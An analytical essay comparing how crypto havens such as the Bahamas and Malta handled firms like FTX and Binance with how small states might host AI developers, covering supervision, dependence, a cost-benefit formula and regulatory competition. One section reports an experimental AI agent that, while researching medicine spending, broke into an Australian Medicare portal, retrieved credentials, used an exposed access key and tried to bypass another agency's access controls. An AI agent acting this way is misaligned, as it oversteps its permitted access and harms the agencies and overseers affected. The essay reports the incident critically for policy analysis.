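| A government announces a firm before anyone supervises it | Publicity came at once, while an examination took months | Yes, and few states have a licence to examine a developer for | Likely to recur, but would mislead fewer customers |
| A small regulator faces a complex firm | Few specialists, and most records abroad | Yes, and the inspectors' task is harder | Likely to recur in a worse form |
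| The host depends on one firm | One big spender in a small country | Only in a small state with a large training site | Possible, but not yet visible |
| Losses fall mostly abroad | Nearly all customers were foreign | Yes, and a model can also harm people who never used it | Likely to recur |
| Rules tighten after a failure and firms move on | A public collapse and a cheap exit | Partly, because large developers cannot leave quickly | Tightening likely, departures mainly among small firms |
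| Reputation disciplines the host | Outsiders saw the failure and blamed the host | Weakly, because failures are easier to miss | Weaker than in crypto |

### Announcements before supervision

Malta's prime minister welcomed Binance before the country had a law to license it under, and Dubai praised FTX's credibility before the company had a local bank account. The publicity helped both governments immediately, while a proper examination would have taken months and might have ended in a refusal. Politicians have the same reason to welcome an AI developer before examining it, and they usually have no licensing decision to wait for, since few countries require AI developers to get a licence.

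The AI safety memoranda that Anthropic signed in South Korea and Singapore in 2026 could give a similar impression of oversight. Someone who reads that a government and a company will cooperate on safety may assume that officials have approved the company's models. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used the memoranda to imply such approval, but a developer with a worse record might use similar agreements to do so.

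Such an announcement would probably do less harm than Binance's Maltese address did. People left money with Binance partly because they believed Malta supervised it. Someone choosing a chatbot mostly cares how well it works and what it costs. False reassurance would matter more to a hospital or a ministry deciding whether to connect a model to its systems.

### Small regulators and complex firms

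Christina Rolle, who heads the Securities Commission of The Bahamas, described her agency's limits in an interview three years after FTX collapsed. According to Fintech News Switzerland, she had expected the country's crypto law to attract "a trickle of exchanges", not one that was perhaps the second largest in the world. Her agency first learned of FTX's problems through social media. With hindsight, she would have put FTX's parent company into liquidation as well as the Bahamian unit, which might have avoided the fight with the American bankruptcy estate. But the commission would probably have needed lawyers and crypto experts from the United States to do it, because the Bahamas did not have enough of its own.

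In 2023 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also urged the Bahamas to give the commission more resources for on-site inspections, partly to "reduce reputational risks", Hartnell reported in *IMF*. The fund repeated the advice the next year.

A frontier model's safety is harder to check than a crypto exchange's reserves because there is no agreed test that shows a model is safe. An inspector with access to an exchange's wallets and records can check whether it holds the bitcoins it owes. Evaluators may find that a model can help with a cyberattack, but if they find nothing, they may have asked the wrong questions. They also need the developer's cooperation.

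Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator in November 2026. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked about the specialists it would need: "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). A country the size of Malta or the Bahamas would have far fewer candidates for those jobs.

A small state could hire outside evaluators at the AI developer's expense, as the Bahamas can now do with crypto firms. Dubai's crypto regulator showed that a small place can pay for a large staff when it has few firms to supervise. But more staff would not remove the temptation to approve a prized firm too early. Malta's regulator was well staffed and still did this with one crypto firm.

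### Dependence on one firm

FTX was a big spender for a country the size of the Bahamas. Rolle estimated that it had probably bought more than $200 million of property in less than a year, which she called "a game changer" for the economy. Its donations included $250,000 to a hunger charity and $1.1 million to a new food security organisation, according to KRDO.

The Bahamian economy as a whole still did well without FTX. It grew by 14.4 percent in 2022 and an estimated 4.3 percent in 2023, and unemployment fell to its lowest level since 2008, according to the IMF's *The Bahamas 2023 Article IV Consultation* (2024). Tourists were returning after the pandemic, and their spending far outweighed anything FTX had brought. The economy grew by a further 3.4 percent in 2024 (IMF, 2026).

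The visible local losses were small in comparison. Time reported that dozens of Bahamian employees lost their jobs, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that FTX left a $55,000 tab unpaid at a Nassau resort. The government depended on FTX mainly for political reasons, because the prime minister had presented its arrival as proof that his policy was working. That alone may have made officials reluctant to look for problems.

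A large training site might make a small country dependent on one developer, since it could become one of the country's biggest users of electricity and a major source of construction work. An office with 200 jobs, like the one OpenAI planned in Singapore, would not make a rich city dependent in this way. A developer with a training site would also depend on its host, so the government could still demand changes after the site opened. If a cloud company owned the building, it could also look for another tenant when the developer left.

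### When hosting a risky firm pays

A government that considers only its own residents gains from hosting a firm if

B > p × H × s

where B is the benefit to the host, p is the probability that the firm fails, H is the total harm if it does, and s is the share of that harm that falls on the host. A host that bears a small share can profit from a firm that makes the world as a whole worse off.

At FTX, H was the roughly $8 billion of customers' money that was missing. Customers in the Bahamas withdrew about $100 million just before the bankruptcy. If that is roughly what local people stood to lose, the Bahamian share was 1.25 percent. This is a loose estimate, because some of those customers may have been foreigners and some residents may not have withdrawn in time.

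The benefit is harder to estimate. FTX spent about $255 million on property, but the sellers gave up their houses in exchange, and some may have lived abroad. Suppose the country's net gain, including wages and gifts, was $50 million.

With a 10 percent chance of failure, the expected loss would have been $10 million for Bahamians, a fifth of the benefit, and $800 million worldwide, 16 times the benefit. On these figures, the Bahamas would have had reason to refuse FTX only if it thought failure was more likely than not, or if Bahamians bore more than 6.25 percent of the harm. A government that wrongly counted the whole $255 million as a gain would have wanted FTX even if failure was certain.

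The result is illustrative, and nothing suggests that Bahamian officials reasoned this way. FTX's customers also eventually recovered their claims in dollars, so $8 billion overstates the final loss.

The calculation also leaves out damage to the country's reputation. Financial services make up an estimated 15 to 20 percent of the Bahamian economy, according to the Central Bank of The Bahamas' *Gross Economic Contribution of the Financial Sector in The Bahamas (2024)* (2025). If a scandal shrank that sector by 5 percent for five years, the country would lose 0.75 to 1 percent of its output each year. Assuming a round figure of $13 billion for the size of the economy, the total loss would be at least about $500 million.

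A 10 percent chance of losing $500 million raises the host's expected loss by $50 million, from $10 million to $60 million. Hosting FTX would then no longer be profitable on average. So reputation can make a government careful, but only if a failure drives away this much business and the government expects it to.

This example uses $235 million, the size of OpenAI's planned investment in Singapore, as the benefit to an AI host. That is generous, because an investment is not the same as a gain to the country. The table shows the host's expected loss from an assumed 1 percent chance of a serious accident, for two invented levels of total harm.

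| Host's share of the harm | Expected loss if total harm is $100 billion | Expected loss if total harm is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $1 million | $100 million |
| 1 percent | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 5 percent | $50 million | $5 billion |
| 25 percent | $250 million | $25 billion |

If the harm is $100 billion, a host has a reason to refuse only if it bears almost a quarter of the harm. If the harm is $10 trillion, that threshold falls to about 0.24 percent. If that larger harm were spread evenly across the world's population, a country of 80 million people, about 1 percent of the total, would refuse, but a country of six million would still gain by this calculation.

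These figures are also illustrative, and they put a dollar value on every kind of harm. No sensible government would accept a 1 percent risk of mass deaths among its citizens for $235 million. But nobody can measure that probability well, so a government that wants the investment can convince itself the risk is close to zero.

The total harm from an AI model also has no obvious upper limit. FTX's customers, lenders and investors could lose only what they had put in, but a model that attacks computer systems can harm organisations that never dealt with its developer.

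### What would reveal an AI failure

FTX's customers exposed its shortfall by trying to withdraw their money, which they could do without understanding its accounts. An AI developer's customers can cancel their subscriptions, but canceling does not reveal whether a model broke into a computer during training. A case from Australia shows how long such an incident can stay hidden.

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent, a model that can act on its own to complete a task, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

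The agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached any patient's records.

OpenAI did not find the breach for almost eight weeks. Government systems also failed to detect it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which led the company to search its records of earlier training and testing and find the breach.

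The rest of the timeline comes from official correspondence described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August after a review of "billions" of runs. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

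The email seems to have been incomplete. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. But in its public statement later that month, OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials, among other things, IT-Online reports. The company may have learned more in the meantime.

Marles's first account also needed correcting. He said the agents' contact with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a state health system and had tried unsuccessfully to get around another agency's access controls. The government had to rely heavily on OpenAI to learn what had happened.

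Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and the portal was an old system that mostly held aggregate statistics. A more damaging attack might have been noticed sooner. But if OpenAI had not searched its records, Australia might still not know about this one. A developer in a lenient host state could avoid such discoveries by deleting its logs or never reviewing them.

Lax supervision of AI would be hard to see from outside, as it was with crypto. A government could pass an impressive AI law and never check whether developers keep records of what their models do. Outside evaluators with access to those records could help, and so could employees who report problems, although FTX's insiders kept quiet for months.

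### Tighter rules, fewer departures

On 10 November 2026 Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident. It plans a regulator that could impose large penalties on developers that refuse independent checks of their models or do not report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The review also suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

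The recommendation on incident reports asks the government only to "consider" making them mandatory and time-bound, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government has not yet said how long a company would have to report. Head Topics reports that the government expects to protect companies that report on time from some penalties. This makes sense because a company that searches its records carefully would otherwise be worse off than one that never looks.

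OpenAI will probably go unpunished. Australian police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, though several local AI experts had called for a prosecution. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

Failures are therefore leading to stricter rules again, but in the country where the harm occurred rather than in the developer's home state. OpenAI could not escape the planned Australian rules by moving its headquarters from California to Dubai. If it stopped selling in Australia, its agents could still reach Australian websites, but Australia would find it much harder to punish a company with no staff, assets or customers there.

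OpenAI had reason to cooperate because it had business in Australia to protect. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to answer questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Altman did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). A developer with no Australian business might not have sent anyone.

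If a host state tightened its rules after an accident, a large developer might plan its next data centre in another country, while a small company that rents its chips could leave within days. Stricter hosts may therefore lose the firms hardest to supervise and keep the ones that other governments already watch.

Crypto havens also serve companies that want customers in countries without detailed rules. Rolle hopes the Bahamas can offer a "rest-of-the world regulatory strategy" to companies that have American or European licences but also want customers in Latin America or parts of Asia. A small state could offer AI companies something similar. The customers' own governments might have no AI regulator, so their protection would depend on the host state's inspectors.

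### What the four places lost

A government trying to attract AI developers might take more care if failures had badly hurt the crypto havens. There is little evidence that they did, and crypto was rarely the only cause of any harm.

| Place | Investment | Bank access | Standing | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | Most of the crypto firms left | Local banks already avoided crypto firms, and grey-listing raised the cost of dealing with foreign banks | A year on the grey list | Weak action on tax crime and company ownership, and a wider corruption scandal |
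| Singapore | No clear loss, and licence applications continued | No clear loss | Criticism in the press and embarrassment over Temasek | The regulator's own decision to turn firms away |
| The Bahamas | An abandoned headquarters and dozens of lost jobs | No clear loss | A lasting association with FTX | An older reputation as a tax haven |
| Dubai | No clear loss, and more firms came | Licensed firms gained bank accounts | Brief embarrassment over FTX | The UAE's grey-listing and disruption in the Gulf |

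Rolle said she did not know whether the Bahamas had fully recovered. In her view, regulators and people who know the industry think her commission handled the collapse well, but the wider public still associates the country with FTX. She expects to be fighting that perception for a long time, just as the country has long fought its image as a tax haven. Her admission that the damage has lasted is fairly credible because it goes against her interest in praising her own agency.

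This damage is hard to find in the economic figures. Risks in the financial sector "remained well contained" during 2022, according to the Central Bank of The Bahamas' *Financial Stability Report 2022* (2023). The IMF found no threat to the country's foreign currency reserves and described its banks as robust, with more than twice the capital the rules required. Investors did demand high interest to lend to the government, but public debt of about 84 percent of annual output could explain this without FTX.

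None of these figures isolates the effect of FTX. The rebound in tourism was strong enough to hide the 1 percent loss of output assumed in the calculation above. Some investors may also have stayed away, and nobody would have recorded the investment the country lost as a result.

Malta's reputation probably suffered the most obvious damage, but mostly for reasons other than crypto. The havens had some reason to worry about their reputations, but there is little evidence that reputational damage hurt any of them as much as a cautious government might have feared.

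Concern for its reputation would probably restrain an AI host even less. AI has no equivalent of FATF's grey list. After the Medicare breach, Albanese complained to Altman and criticised the company's delay rather than American regulation. A small state that had loudly advertised a developer's arrival might attract more of the blame, as the Bahamas did with FTX. The United States could also refuse to license that state's next shipment of advanced chips.

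### Does competition between states weaken AI rules?

Even countries that are not trying to attract foreign companies may loosen their AI rules because they fear falling behind. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which describes how governments and AI companies argue that safety rules would let a rival power win. He cites a ten-year ban on American states' AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 but never became law. Its supporters warned that without the ban, the United States would lose the race to China.

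Crypto havens such as the Bahamas wanted to attract foreign companies, while a government in Abiri's account wants its own companies to move faster. Either motive can lead a government to loosen its rules. An American developer can benefit from both by telling Washington that strict rules would help China and telling London that investment will go wherever the rules are friendlier.

Abiri argues that this sacrifice does not even make a country safer. He doubts that a country which moves faster will keep its lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He also disputes that rules slow companies down much more than they help, since clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Nor does he think being ahead makes a country safer, because the same dangerous abilities soon spread to its adversaries.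 If every country makes the same sacrifice, all of them give up protection and none gains a lasting advantage.

The argument about leads is the strongest of the three, though Abiri's figures predate the models of 2026. Countries whose models score similarly on tests can also differ widely in chips, money or the number of people using their models. Even a lead of a few months might matter if AI systems were helping to build their successors. Abiri would reply that racing would then be even more dangerous, because nobody would have time to check the systems before relying on them.

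His claim that rules help innovation is weaker. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, and one review of that research found generally small effects on competitiveness. This suggests that companies can tolerate such rules, but not that they benefit from them. A requirement to wait 90 days before using a new model would also deliberately slow developers, so the case for it has to be that the added safety is worth the delay.

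Competition between states can also improve rules. Countries that try different approaches can learn from each other's results, and a company facing an arbitrary government can move elsewhere. This might matter in cases like the American order of June 2026, which Anthropic complained about and which arrived without detailed reasons. Officials have a reason to explain their decisions better if a developer could plausibly move abroad, even if it never does.

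Regulatory sandboxes, or supervised trials, are a modest version of this experiment. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up. Ahern (2025) writes in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that governments see an early sandbox partly as a way to attract AI businesses. About 70 percent of EU countries had sandboxes for financial technology in 2024. Regulators can use sandboxes to learn whether existing rules suit a new product. Studies have also found that venture investment in financial technology tended to rise in countries that introduced them.

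The correlation doesn't prove that sandboxes brought the investment, since a country may open one because its technology sector is already growing. Ahern notes that little research exists on how well sandboxes work, and that they need a lot of staff to help a few companies. She also warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies choose the country whose regulator interprets the law most conveniently. The EU's AI sandboxes limit this danger because they cannot relax the law or certify that a product complies with it. They are also aimed at products such as software for screening job applicants, so they offer little guidance on supervising the training of a frontier model.

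Regulatory experiments work best when the results are visible and the people at risk can influence the decision. Countries could safely try different deadlines for incident reports or different ways to pay outside evaluators, then compare how many problems each approach uncovered. Removing all limits on AI training would be much harder to justify as an experiment, because a failure might stay hidden or harm people in countries that never agreed to it.

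Companies can use their freedom to leave to resist good rules as well as bad ones. Anthropic could name Vienna or London as places it might move to when it objected to a secretive order, but a competitor could do the same over a safety test it expected to fail. The host government would need to find out why the company wanted to come, which the Bahamas had trouble doing with FTX even though it had the power to inspect it.
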